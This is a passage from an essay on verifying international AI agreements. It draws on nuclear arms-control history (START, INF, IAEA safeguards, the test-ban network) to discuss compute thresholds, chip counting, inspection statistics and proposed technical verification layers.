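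Panda and McKeon also urge technical people to prepare now, even if a political opening looks unlikely, and to bring technical advisers together. The example of the Group of Scientific Experts strongly supports this advice. In 2023, Baker similarly recommended that governments build an incomplete verification system for AI early, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Panda and McKeon themselves propose an exchange between verification experts.

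Such contacts can begin without governments. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and within months American seismologists were running instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site. The Reagan administration had not arranged the visit and was not eager for it, but the visit made it harder to argue that Moscow would never allow foreign monitors near its tests.

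American and Chinese experts already meet unofficially on related subjects. In December 2025 non-government specialists from the two countries met in Vienna to discuss how they might cooperate on AI and nuclear energy, according to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, wants AI companies to send representatives to such unofficial and semi-official talks, because they know things about the technology that diplomats do not. But much of what company representatives know is commercially valuable, and American officials may treat a detailed conversation with Chinese engineers as a leak. Seismologists had an easier time because they could talk about earthquake research, which was open and shared.

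These statements and proposals would oblige people to do very little, at least so far:

| Step | Date | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear use | November 2024 | Nothing legally; the leaders stated a principle with no means of checking it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 2026 | Nothing; employees made a request to the American government |
| Panda and McKeon's expert exchange | September 2026 | Nothing; it is a proposal |
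| US–China incident channel and dialogue | September 2026 | Both governments promised to set up the channel and meet, but have published no duty to report a particular kind of incident |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | November 2026 | Nothing that either side has published |
| Amodei's principles | November 2026 | Nothing unless Congress turns them into law, which would then bind American developers |

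### Decades and months

The nuclear sequence took 28 years from the hotline to START I, and the AI sequence has barely begun. The superpowers took two and a half years to get from deciding to hold the Joint Verification Experiment to signing verification rules. If algorithms kept improving at the rate MIRI's drafters assume, the computing needed for a given level of ability would fall about sixteenfold in that time, so a cap on computing chosen at the start of such talks would be badly out of date by the end. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the pacing letter, wrote that many experts think AI could begin improving itself explosively within two years.

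Researchers at Perry World House argue that the speed of AI research matters less for reducing military risk than how quickly armed forces can adopt AI. Adoption takes years because they have to change their training, doctrine and routines, so an agreement on AI in nuclear command could stay relevant for some time. This argument is persuasive for military uses of AI, but it does not help with limits on training AI models, because a model might be dangerous even if no army has adopted it.

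The nuclear timescale is also a poor guide to how fast governments can move. For most of those years, at least one government did not want an agreement on the terms available, and the last stage was often short.

| Agreement | From early talks or signature to result | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958–1963 | 10 days of talks in Moscow |
| INF Treaty | 1981–1987 | 9 months after Gorbachev stopped linking it to missile defence |
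| Verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit | 1974–1990 | 30 months from the decision to hold the joint experiment |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1958–1996 | 32 months of formal negotiation |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | 1986 | 5 months after the Chernobyl disaster |

The accident convention is an encouraging precedent for the AI incident channel, although it took a disaster to produce it. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. By late September governments had adopted a treaty that obliged them to report such accidents. Diplomats working on AI might also move quickly after a disaster, but only if someone had already worked out what to report and to whom.

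Waiting for each stage to finish before starting the next would therefore be a mistake in AI. The incident channel, the expert exchange and trials of ways to measure training could go ahead together, because none requires either side to accept a limit. Limits are riskier because a bad one can push work somewhere harder to watch, but governments can draft and test them before they are ready to sign. Even in the nuclear case, the superpowers signed the hotline agreement and the Partial Test Ban Treaty 46 days apart.

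## Choosing what to count and limit

Before governments can check compliance with a limit, they have to decide what it will apply to, and they can seldom count what they fear. In the Cold War, each superpower feared an attack by the other and improvements in the other's warheads, but their treaties counted missile launchers and bombers. The IAEA counts kilograms of uranium and plutonium.

A warhead design is information, so a state can keep it in a safe and improve it in secret, leaving nothing for a satellite to see. Intentions are even harder to observe. A launcher for a long-range missile is big, expensive and slow to build, and the missile can't be fired without one. Bomb material is just as hard to do without because, as Baker points out, making it is the hardest step toward a weapon. IAEA analysts trace the plausible routes by which a state could get this material, and the IAEA specifies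 in its safeguards glossary that this work involves no judgement about whether the state intends to take one.

### The significant quantity

The IAEA's unit for nuclear material is the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of that isotope. For uranium below 20 per cent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further. The figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

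The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Metallic plutonium would take seven to ten days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Materials that can be converted faster therefore need closer monitoring.

The figures date from 1980, and the one for plutonium is higher than the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, which was about 6 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit plutonium sites about twice as often. Member states, which already underfund the agency, would have to pay for the extra visits, so changing the figure has become a political question.

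AI negotiators should expect the same trouble with a compute threshold, and they would have to revise theirs much more often. If 4 kg is a fair guide to what a skilled designer needs today, the plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen by about a third in eight decades, whereas better AI methods cut the computing needed for a given result by that much in months.

### Counting rules

Treaties on missiles and bombers needed rules for counting warheads based on what inspectors and satellites could see. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Every Trident D-5, an American submarine missile, counted as eight warheads regardless of how many it carried. This was easy to check, but it became inaccurate as the two sides took warheads off their missiles. Under these rules, the United States had more than 5,900 warheads in July 2009, when it had deployed about 2,200, according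 to *New START* (Pifer, 2010).

New START counted the actual warheads on each missile, so inspectors had to check how many each one carried. The US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains that a launcher counted as deployed only if it held a missile, whereas START I had treated launchers as loaded. Counting the weapons on board would not have worked for bombers, because neither air force normally kept nuclear weapons on them, so negotiators counted each bomber as one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" rule because each bomber could carry 6 to 20 weapons, and pointed out that it left room under the ceiling for more warheads on fast missiles. The treaty also counted every warhead on a long-range missile, whether nuclear or conventional. Pifer explains that telling the two apart would have required far more intrusive inspections.

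An AI agreement would face a similar choice. Under an attribution rule, each declared chip would count as doing all the training it could. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. It would be counted as having done a dozen training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, even if its chips had only been used to answer customers' questions. A rule based on actual use would be fairer, but the other side would need evidence of what the chips had been doing.

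### Two tests for a technology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared attempts to control two dozen military technologies and proposed two tests of how hard a technology is to limit. The first is whether outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use. If they can't, the parties need closer inspection, because a civilian plant could hide a weapons programme. The second is how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry and the armed forces. If it is widely used, inspectors learn a lot that the agreement doesn't cover, so states are less willing to let them in.

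| | Military use is easy to tell apart | Military use is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states agreed limits, at first without inspectors | Nuclear material: states agreed limits and accepted intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: states agreed limits and watched from a distance | Biotechnology: states agreed a ban with no inspections |

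A technology's place in this table can change. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 partly because Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while space rockets were still on open pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

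Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fail both tests. Military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, the differences will lie in software that no government wants to show, and AI is spreading through the whole economy. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies their framework only to the computing behind the largest models, which he places between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial installation that draws a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

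They differ partly because they are thinking of different agreements. Vaynman and Volpe had military AI in mind, so their inspectors would need to know what a system is for. A cap on training would apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would only need to tell a large training run from other computing. That makes the first test easier to pass but not the second, since the building would still contain trade secrets.

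Putting missiles in silos made them easier to count, though the superpowers did it for other reasons. Governments could deliberately make AI training easier to count and limit by requiring separate buildings for large training runs, or chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such chips among the things engineers would have to start developing early.

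### Chips and uranium

Most AI treaty proposals would count chips, as the IAEA counts nuclear material. Chips are like nuclear material in some ways and very different in others.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many countries mine uranium, but few can enrich it | A small number of factories make almost all the advanced ones |
| Electricity | A centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium a year can run on well under a megawatt | 29,000 chips of the kind used in the example below need roughly 40 megawatts |
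| Traces | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth | Heat and power use, which other computing also produces |
| What it makes | Bombs, each of which needs its own material | Model weights, which anyone who has them can copy |
| Civilian use | Mainly power stations | Almost every industry |
| Substitutes | None for a nuclear bomb | Better algorithms and better data |

Chips are easier to control than uranium when it comes to supply and electricity. Chip factories depend on a few suppliers of special memory and of the machines that print the circuits. Horowitz and Kahn called this concentration temporary in AI Frontiers, but Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, thinks it is considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those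 already sold. Control is also easier because chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years.

The comparison is weakest after training ends, because model weights can be copied and plutonium cannot. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Barnett estimates that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and a state that claimed to have deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy. Other governments may still have weeks to stop a bomb after the IAEA discovers that plutonium is missing, but they may have nothing left to seize if they discover an illegal training run after it ends.

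Civilian use also makes chips harder to limit. Horowitz and Kahn add in AI Frontiers that if free models slightly behind the leaders are good enough for most business and military work, states will have little need for large stocks of controlled chips. This is a strong objection to using chip limits to keep useful AI from other countries, but a weaker one to capping the largest training runs, which still need huge numbers of chips.

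### How many chips a threshold means

To find out how many chips a developer needs to reach a compute threshold, divide the threshold by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips = training compute ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training).

Reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) would take about 29,000 chips, if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer willing to wait a full year would need about 7,900.

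Other estimates are of the same order. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, who thinks a run ten times larger would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. The formula gives 290,000. It assumes the speed of Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, running at about 40 per cent of its maximum. Newer chips are two or three times as fast, so 10,000 to 15,000 of them would be enough for the smaller run. A treaty therefore has to count total computing performance rather than the number of chips, just as START I counted different types of missile as carrying different numbers of warheads.

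The largest training runs have probably now passed the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in this example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about five times that amount.

Now suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with a ninth of the computing, or about 3,200 chips for 100 days. Those chips would draw 4 or 5 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory. In general,

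chips after *t* years = 29,000 ÷ *gᵗ*,

where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency.

A gain of three times a year is near the low end of current estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several measurements close to it. In one, a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. But Anson Ho, who contributed to some of the earlier estimates, now puts his best guess at ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He explains why in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The direct estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also have a median of about ten, but range from 2 to 400. The highest serious estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*,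 is that the computing needed halves every two months.

One reason for the spread is that developers often do not publish how much computing they used, so each trend line depends on a handful of models. Developers can also tune models to the tests. Part of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. MIRI's method tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least computing so far, so it probably includes models trained on the output of stronger ones. A treaty that stopped new leading models from appearing would shrink that part of the gain.

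*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. If so, a developer restricted to smaller runs would benefit less from new methods, and the cap would last longer. But the evidence is thin. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger, where the results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year.

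The table applies these rates to the example. Its last column shows when 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, could do the job in 100 days.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Ho works it out | 5,800 | 9.4 |
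| 3 times | Close to several rates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3,200 | 6.8 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 290 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 8 | 1.8 |

At the slower rates, a compute threshold could remain useful for about as long as SALT I did. At MIRI's rate, it would fail in under two years, whereas START I took more than three years to enter into force. MIRI campaigns for a halt, and a high estimate makes a halt seem more urgent. But it also makes MIRI's own thresholds seem less durable unless governments restrict research too.

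### What a training threshold misses

Even a threshold that governments kept up to date would leave gaps, because developers can now improve a model's results without further training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better with more computing at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a separate loophole. Regulators could limit computing at the time of use instead, but those limits would also become outdated as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result.

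Developers can also use a finished model to make another with much less computing. Further training on a special subject typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho gives an early example in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the large model's ability for 3 per cent of its training compute. Total compute can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

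A rule that covers only public releases also misses models that companies keep for internal use, as do outside counts based on public announcements. A company could use such a model to train a smaller one that stays under the limit, or to find better algorithms that make the limit obsolete. The threshold therefore has to apply to the training run, whatever the company plans to do with the model.

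### Proposed alternatives

The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes an initial ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above 10²¹, and requires the parties to meet at least once a year because dangerous systems will need less computing over time. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so regulators would have to raise a fixed threshold or handle many more models.

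Both can be right because they apply to different rules. A regulator who wants to examine only the few leading models has to raise the threshold as those models grow. A treaty that bans a dangerous level of ability has to lower the threshold, and each reduction brings more companies and smaller buildings under inspection. Those companies will resist, much as the IAEA's members resist paying for a smaller significant quantity.

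Another option is to test what models can do. Miotti's draft would let individual states add rules based on test scores, the number of weights or particular dangerous abilities. Tests come closer to measuring what people fear, but a model must be trained before it can be tested, and by then it can be copied. Scher and Thiergart also think the science of such tests is too young to establish many of the properties that matter. Counting weights is easy but shows little about what a model can do, since smaller models keep overtaking larger ones.

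Limits on hardware would avoid the need to measure each run. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. They also suggest restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links, with external links fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for a large joint training run. Barnett mentions a similar cap on the memory of any cluster that inspectors do not monitor. Such limits would hold up better than a threshold for a single run, but new training methods that send less data between sites would weaken them. The chips inside a permitted group would also still become more useful every year.

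Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, for instance by banning certain kinds of attack. Outsiders can often see an attack even when they could not see the program behind it. But this approach lets a state respond only after the damage is done, which may be acceptable for a cyberattack but would be useless against the loss of control over a superintelligent system.

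For that danger, a training threshold backed by a count of chips still looks like the best available option, mainly because it can give a warning before the model exists. Its drafters could reduce the political problem by making the threshold fall every year unless the parties agree otherwise, so that a deadlock would tighten the limit instead of letting it weaken. They would still have to choose how fast it falls, and current estimates of the right rate differ by a factor of nearly thirty.

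## Checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones

Once governments have agreed what to count, each one has to declare how many it has and where they are. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is accurate and look for anything it leaves out. Nuclear inspectors have a good record of checking declared sites but a poor record of discovering secret ones, which intelligence agencies have usually found for them.

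Even a false declaration helps inspectors. Baker points out that if a state reports only a national total of missiles, a rival would need to know about many bases to disprove a false total. If the state has to report the number at every base, a visit to one base can expose a lie.

### From the first declaration to the factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, the American and Soviet governments first exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and site it covered. Inspectors visited the declared sites within three months after the treaty took effect in June 1988 to check the figures, and then watched the other side destroy its missiles. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors gave 16 hours' notice but named the site only after they had landed. Their hosts then had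 nine hours to get them there, which left little time to move a missile that should not have been on the base.

New START relied more on routine reporting. Every six months the United States and Russia exchanged a full list of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations and identification numbers. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving its base for repair. By February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation, they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, their hosts opened its front end, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. They could also check identification numbers against the latest notifications, so a missile in the wrong place would stand out. The inspections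 stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so New START had none for almost six of its fifteen years.

The IAEA inspects civilian plants far more often, and it saves effort with seals and cameras. Inspectors count the material in a store once and seal the containers. If the seals are intact on the next visit and the cameras show that nobody has touched the containers, they can rely on the old count. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors checked about 25,000 seals a year. Some operators also have to log each delivery as it arrives and keep the material in place for a fixed time, so that inspectors who turn up at random can check the log against it. The IAEA also checks each plant against its floor plans, starting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

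Inspectors can monitor a factory by checking what leaves it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. The plant still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a missile the INF Treaty had banned. The Americans could not go inside, but they patrolled the fence, measured what came out and could X-ray any container big enough to hold the banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The United States and Russia left this kind of monitoring out of New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

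Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips, which makes gate monitoring more practical, but inspectors at the gate could miss chips because they are so small. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything smaller than a missile stage. Factories make AI chips on silicon discs that each hold about 60 large ones, and a standard carrying case holds 25 discs, so 20 cases could hold the 29,000 chips that are enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor production inside the factory. Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines and checking whether the factory buys more materials than its declared output requires.

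### The limits of counting

Uranium and plutonium are harder to count than missiles, because much of the material moves through a plant as powder or liquid. Inspectors compare what should be there with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

If every measurement were perfect, any result above zero would mean that material was missing. But at a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, a measurement error of 1 per cent creates an uncertainty of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is the standard deviation, an agency that wants a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, can rely on the accounts only for losses above roughly 260 kg.

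Gaps of this size occur. In 2003 the Japanese government reported that the accounts for an older plant at Tokai were 206 kg short after 25 years of operation. It later recalculated the gap as 59 kg, and the IAEA did not accuse Japan of diverting any of it. The IAEA therefore never relies on accounts alone. It also uses seals, cameras and floor plans, and the combination seems to work. Baker found no case in which a state had diverted a significant quantity from a declared plant under full safeguards.

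Accounting for AI computing would have the same weakness. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, so an error of 1 per cent amounts to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors could enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in a single building of this size, because the error is only about an eighth of that limit. But the error is 13 times the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement. To enforce that ceiling, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as their total computation.

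Where inspectors can count items one by one, as they can with fuel rods or chips, they can check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the items is missing or altered and inspectors check *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of items are missing, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The size of the stock hardly matters: if the same share is missing, 300 checks work nearly as well for a million chips as for ten thousand. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Its inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers, in case a state has emptied a few, and precise measurements of a small sample, in case it has taken a little from many.

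The formula covers only the items on the list. If a state keeps 10,000 chips in a building it never declared, nothing is missing from its declared stock, and inspectors could check every declared chip without learning anything about the others.

### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found all the reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on a bomb in other buildings there that Iraq had not declared and inspectors had no routine right to enter. Foreign governments learned how far the programme had advanced only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

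The diplomats who negotiated the safeguards rules around 1970 knew the rules did not cover secret plants. According to the histories Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to find such plants and report them. They also thought that most states could not build a complete supply chain on their own, that no government would let inspectors roam its territory, and that the IAEA had no good way to search anyway. Iraq showed that they had trusted the intelligence agencies too much, and by then their other assumptions were also out of date.

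In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on a model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adopts one must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, research that uses no nuclear material and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country to look for the tiny particles that enrichment and reprocessing leave behind.

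The protocol is voluntary, and evaluations under it are slow. The IAEA reported that for 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states that had adopted it had undeclared nuclear activity.

Inspectors also need to know where to look. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's routine work did not provide the main lead in any of them. Intelligence agencies supplied all or most of the leads in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and inspectors in Iraq relied on special powers they gained after the war. Routine work had some success in North Korea, where the first inspections in 1992 showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The United States then provided satellite images of two suspicious sites, and North Korea refused to open the sites to inspectors.

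Intelligence agencies can be wrong, however, and their governments have their own interests. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The American and British governments had cited the alleged attempt as evidence against Iraq, and they invaded later that month. Even an inspectorate that depends on tips has the important job of testing them in a way that other countries will believe.

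The IAEA does much of this testing by comparing sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that analysts review each state roughly once a year, using the state's own reports, inspection results and any other information available, such as trade data, news and tips from other governments. Syria, for example, said that it had bought barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the IAEA found shipping documents that gave the purpose as acid filtration. The discrepancy contributed to the agency's conclusion in 2011 that a building Israel had bombed in 2007 was very likely a secret reactor, though it was not proof on its own.

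The test-ban sensor network can discover a secret nuclear test without a tip. Its planned 337 facilities include laboratories and four kinds of station. Three kinds detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and the fourth samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its waves reach different stations. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that probably came from it.

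Andersson Sundén and colleagues want something similar for AI, a "Global AI Monitoring Network" that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. But most of these data come from the states and companies under inspection, whereas seismic waves cross borders without a government's consent. The network would therefore work more like the IAEA's yearly reviews than like seismometers.

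### Baker's case that AI verification is manageable

Baker's 2023 study is the most detailed analysis of what this history implies for AI. Baker wrote most of it as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, using treaty texts, a textbook on safeguards, negotiating histories and reports on compliance. Baker examined how often each type of verification system missed a serious violation. In each family of treaties, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure, while weaker systems have had several.

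| Family | Strongest system | Its known record | Record of weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Safeguards with an Additional Protocol | One known test, in Iran, where the IAEA detected undeclared work | Older safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| US–Soviet/Russian limits | Inspections, data exchange and satellites under INF, START I and New START | One allegation of a serious secret violation, a Russian missile that the US detected | Accusations under earlier treaties, mostly ambiguous |
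| Test bans | International sensor network | Detected all six North Korean tests | A possible test in 1979 that nobody has confirmed |

Baker then considers the objections that governments would probably raise to rules on AI training that uses large numbers of specialised chips: the risk to secrets, the cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. For each one, Baker looks for a nuclear system that faced a similar or greater difficulty and still worked. For example, the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, so governments should be able to disclose the locations of data centres. Baker concludes that preparation could turn the problems of AI verification from unprecedented to "historically manageable". Governments would need an early, partial inspection system and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, both of which Baker calls "tall orders".

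The cost estimate compares AI inspections with the IAEA's work in three ways:

| Measure | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Places to inspect | About 2,900 inspections a year | 100–1,000 large data centres, most of them probably without leading chips |
| Items to examine each year | About 165,000, including seals | 58,000–580,000 |
| Output lost to interruptions | 0.002% of the world economy | 0.006% of the world economy |

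The range for chips assumes that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, that the world has 2.5 billion AI chips, and that inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the chips used in the violation. Baker warns that these figures are extremely rough.

They hold up fairly well under harsher assumptions. Suppose algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so that after two years a violation takes about 1,100 chips instead of 10,000, and inspectors must repeat their checks every 100 days. If the world has 20 million AI chips rather than 2.5 billion, inspectors would need to examine about 150,000 a year, close to the IAEA's present workload. That number would keep rising as algorithms improved, but the cost of in-person inspections in an agreement's early years is not a good reason to reject it.

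The claim that verification would be manageable is weaker, because Baker considers each difficulty separately and draws the precedents from different systems. The precedents for detailed access to private industry come from the IAEA, and those for inspection between armed rivals come from treaties that counted a few hundred large objects at military bases. An agreement between the United States and China would need both kinds of inspection, and no nuclear agreement has combined them.

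The record of success is also short, because the strongest nuclear systems have faced only a few known attempts to cheat. A system that missed half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. Undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Baker reasonably replies that the small number of attempts is some evidence that states expected to be caught. But the Russian missile is a less encouraging case than it looks in the table. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. It made its accusation about five years after Russia began developing the missile, a long delay by the standards of AI.

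### Six layers for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes up the technical preparations that the 2023 study had called for. It starts from four things that a verifier has to establish: that the declared training runs happened as described, that the resulting models meet the agreed rules, that the declared chips have not done other large jobs in secret, and that there is no large undeclared group of chips anywhere else. A verification system is only as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is hardest to verify.

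They propose six layers of verification, each of which would try to cover all four.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip produces a signed record of the programs and data it has used | Research; current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | A separate device copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared job | Research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
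| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared job | Research; the meters are simple but the analysis is not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and can report a lie | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Governments already do this |

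The sensor layer shows why the technical layers are difficult. During a long training run, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals. A verifier could pick one interval at random, repeat the calculation from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result matches the next copy. A match would confirm that the declared work was real. The verifier would then add up the computing in all the declared jobs and compare the total with the amount implied by the power readings, to see whether the chips had done anything else. But repeated calculations rarely match exactly, a developer might fake the saved copies, and power use is only a rough guide to computing. Repeating the work would also require a computer that both sides trusted and that would not give away the model.

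Security features inside the chip would give a more direct view, but the inspected state may have designed or built the chip. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies' products. Fixing a hardware flaw usually requires replacing the chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker's earlier estimate therefore seems incomplete, since it gave figures only for the inspections.

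Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". If each layer independently missed half of all violations, fewer than 2 per cent would escape all six. But a small, loyal and well-guarded team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies at once, so the three layers that depend on people are likely to fail together. GPT-4, however, had 287 publicly listed contributors and Google's Gemini had 1,254, and it is hard to keep that many people quiet. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

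### What could start now

Scher and Thiergart would begin with the kind of inspection the IAEA already does. States would report where their AI chips are, inspectors would visit and count them, and cameras would record any chips leaving. This needs no new technology. Inspection would be easier if owners moved their chips into a few buildings.

Like Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues would guard against undeclared chips mainly by tracking chips from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart think searches might find secret data centres with more than 50,000 chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect buildings as useful supplements to chip tracking, partly because hiding a data centre takes extra contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal it.

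Chips might eventually report their own location. A server at a known place would send a signal, and the chip would send back a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2.

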